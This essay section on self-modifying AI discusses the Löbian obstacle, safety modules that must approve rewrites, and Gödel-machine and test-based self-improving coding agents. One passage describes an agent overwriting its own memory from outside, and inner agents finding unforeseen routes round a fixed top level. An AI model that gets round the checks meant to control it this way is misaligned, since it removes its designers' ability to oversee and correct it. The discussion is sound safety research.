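### Verifying one program at a time

The same critic, a graduate student who had done verification work, also argued that an agent can do without a general statement of self-trust. The critic's example was a C program with a record of the state of the world, a number for utility, and a function that chooses actions. The program considers replacing this function with one that will always give higher utility from some step onwards. No procedure can determine whether this holds for every possible function, but the program can pick a replacement that is easy to check. It can divide the states into finitely many groups, list which groups might follow which, and check the list.

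The valve controller could use this method on a routine that opens the valve whenever the pressure is high:

| Pressure now | New routine | Possible pressure at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| low | keeps the valve shut | low or normal |
| normal | keeps the valve shut | normal or high |
| high | opens the valve | normal or high |

The pipe bursts only if the pressure rises above "high". No row allows that, so the pipe never bursts. The controller has proved this without assuming that its theory is sound. The critic pointed out that such techniques have worked very well on fairly complex systems.

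The researcher answered that MIRI's work had started from the same idea, that every rewrite must come with a proof. An AI can check its immediate successor's code in detail, but not the code of the millionth program in the line, which a much smarter program will have built on principles the first AI does not understand. The first AI has to infer that the millionth will be safe from the fact that each program in the line builds only safe ones. If the new routine in the valve example may later adopt any other routine that it proves safe, the controller would need rows for all of those routines, and it could fill them in only by assuming that whatever the new routine proves is true.

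Another participant in the debate imagined an AI that bakes cakes with a robot arm, in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, including the module, but the module must approve each rewrite. The participant asked whether the module would really object if the AI replaced a slow sorting method with a faster one. It would have no reason to, since both return the same list, and the proof of this does not depend on trusting later proofs. Löb's theorem becomes relevant when the AI proposes a smarter safety module that will approve actions the present one cannot assess. An AI could therefore improve a great deal without meeting the obstacle, as long as it does not change the module that judges its rewrites.

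### One model among many

A commenter on the announcement objected to the choice of model, arguing that a self-improving AI could also be treated as something like the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions according to which settings win more games. The commenter added that if there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one would almost certainly be irrelevant. They preferred to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile to help good people into positions of influence.

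Yudkowsky replied that he would also welcome a paper on economies if it showed how one economy could build another while all prices still derived from the same fixed values. A formal model lets people state exactly what it cannot do. For example, the 2013 paper let people explain why separating a suggester from a verifier fails for agents that maximise expected utility, whose estimates can fall with new evidence. He compared the paper to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which had helped him state precisely what he disliked about it. He said that a list of five important properties missing from the tiling design would make the effort worthwhile.

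This is a good reason to formalise something, but a weaker reason to choose proof-based agents. Later evidence on that choice is mixed. The procrastination paradox also affects Christiano's probabilistic logic, so at least one failure found in proof-based agents is not unique to them. But Demski has abandoned the Löbian approach for a probabilistic one.

### Whether a fixed top level would be enough

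In *seeking collaborators*, Demski defines tiling without mentioning proofs. A set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification will change them. In 2024 a commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was, and preferred research on systems with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm never changes, though what it learns may become very powerful. The commenter put current deep learning in this class and thought that its safety might be easier to establish.

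A commenter on the 2013 announcement had similarly suggested giving an AI fixed procedures for thinking and deciding, and a store of beliefs that changes. Such an AI would be unable to overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, even if it wrongly concluded that it should. But the commenter saw a problem, because the goal would be part of the fixed code but would make sense only in terms of the changing beliefs.

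Demski asked how anyone could be confident that a system nobody understands does not improve itself. It might include inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. Results about what a learning system converges to would not settle this, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The commenter answered that good guarantees for the whole system would imply that any inner agents were contained, but doubted that people could work out suitable training methods within two decades.

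A fixed top level avoids the obstacle only if it keeps control. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent could use a robot arm to overwrite its own memory from outside, and an inner agent might find similar routes that the designer had not considered.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine has no fixed top level, apart from some of its hardware. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, the cost of computing and a utility function. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this target theorem:

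The utility of switching to the replacement at time t is higher than the utility of continuing the search at time t.

The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. Once the machine has the proof, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The second half of the comparison covers every better replacement the searcher might find later, so if the target theorem is true, switching now is better than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber states this as a global optimality theorem, assuming that the machine's formal system is consistent. He argues that the comparison also guards against destructive later rewrites, because the utility of switching already takes into account everything the replacement will do, including its own rewrites.

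If the system can calculate both utilities exactly, consistency is enough to prevent it from proving a false target theorem, since it could also refute that theorem. Otherwise, a consistent but unsound system may prove a false one. The axioms about the environment may also be wrong. For example, an axiom stating that the valve never sticks could support a proof in favour of a disastrous rewrite.

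The optimality theorem describes the rewrites the machine makes, but does not guarantee that it will make any. Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite is an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the initial program is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose each press earns 1, no step can earn more, and 1,000 steps remain. Pressing from now on earns 1,000. Continuing the search uses at least one step, so it earns at most 999 whatever the machine later proves. The machine can therefore establish that pressing is better without trusting its later proofs. This example is an exception to Fallenstein and Soares's argument that a Gödel machine cannot prove any rewrite better than continuing unchanged, because the replacement is already the best possible policy.

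After this rewrite the machine only presses the lever. If the replacement must keep searching for proofs, the obstacle returns. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine cannot in general infer that they will be good from the fact that it will have proved them good. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same difficulty for a Gödel machine that must choose between two successors with slightly different proof searchers.

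The machine may also change its axioms. Schmidhuber gives the example of adding theorems that already follow from them, which saves time but doesn't let the machine prove anything new. He also sketches a version for unreliable hardware, in which statements are true only with some probability. He notes that if a prediction has a probability below 1, observing a different outcome does not contradict it. This prevents some inconsistencies between the axioms and the world, but gives the machine no reason to trust a successor's proofs.

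### Testing rewrites instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs with tests. They argue that nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial without making restrictive assumptions. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one setting may confuse it in another. Their system develops coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The agents rewrite their own tools and working methods, but the language model stays the same.

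In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the child on coding tasks. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, since a weaker agent may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

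Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that the scores that guided earlier systems correlated only weakly, at 0.27 to 0.44, with how well an agent's descendants later did. They instead pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a measure with correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 2 and 1, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 7. A did better than B, but A and its children passed only 9 of their 30 tests, while B and its children passed 17, so the system is more likely to continue from B.

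The system reached 56.7% on tasks from SWE-bench, compared with 53.3% and 50% for two earlier methods. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the set contained 60 tasks, so the system beat the better earlier method by two tasks. The paper also cites a later result of 78.3% on this set, with a different language model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of how well each line will do could imitate the Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that every test can start afresh, that proofs use none of the budget and that each rewrite uses one unit of it. Schmidhuber's machine gets only one run, so it cannot start afresh after a bad rewrite, such as one that makes a valve controller flood a building.

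Neither system faces the Löbian obstacle, because a procedure outside the agents chooses the parents and tests the children. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let the agents modify this procedure. No agent yet has to trust a successor's judgement, so the benchmark gains are not evidence of what happens when one does. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also make the modification procedure editable.

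Tests also reveal little about rare failures. If a rewritten controller passes all 60 of a set of independent tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That figure applies only to situations like those in the tests, not to successors the controller has yet to build. In his announcement, Yudkowsky had called average scores on test problems unsuitable for rewrites that could cause a catastrophe.

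Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address part of this problem by limiting the total risk across the whole series of rewrites. For example, a system might allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first rewrite, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. Later rewrites need stronger evidence, so the system will miss some real improvements. The guarantee covers only the objective that the tests measure, so a rewrite that raises the score while damaging something else can still pass.

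### Proofs in recent systems

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) concerns self-modifying agents that write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. When Lean accepts an agent's proof of a mathematical theorem, this is evidence that the agent is good at proving theorems. A substitute for the Gödel machine's target theorem would have to be about the effects of running the rewritten agent.

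*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improving program that can simulate itself for a limited time, then adapts it to accept only rewrites that come with a proof of the target theorem. The axioms and utility function are supplied from outside, and the program can read but not change them. The paper claims that the adapted program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee of optimality. If so, it would also face the Löbian obstacle, because read-only axioms give every successor the same theory as its parent.
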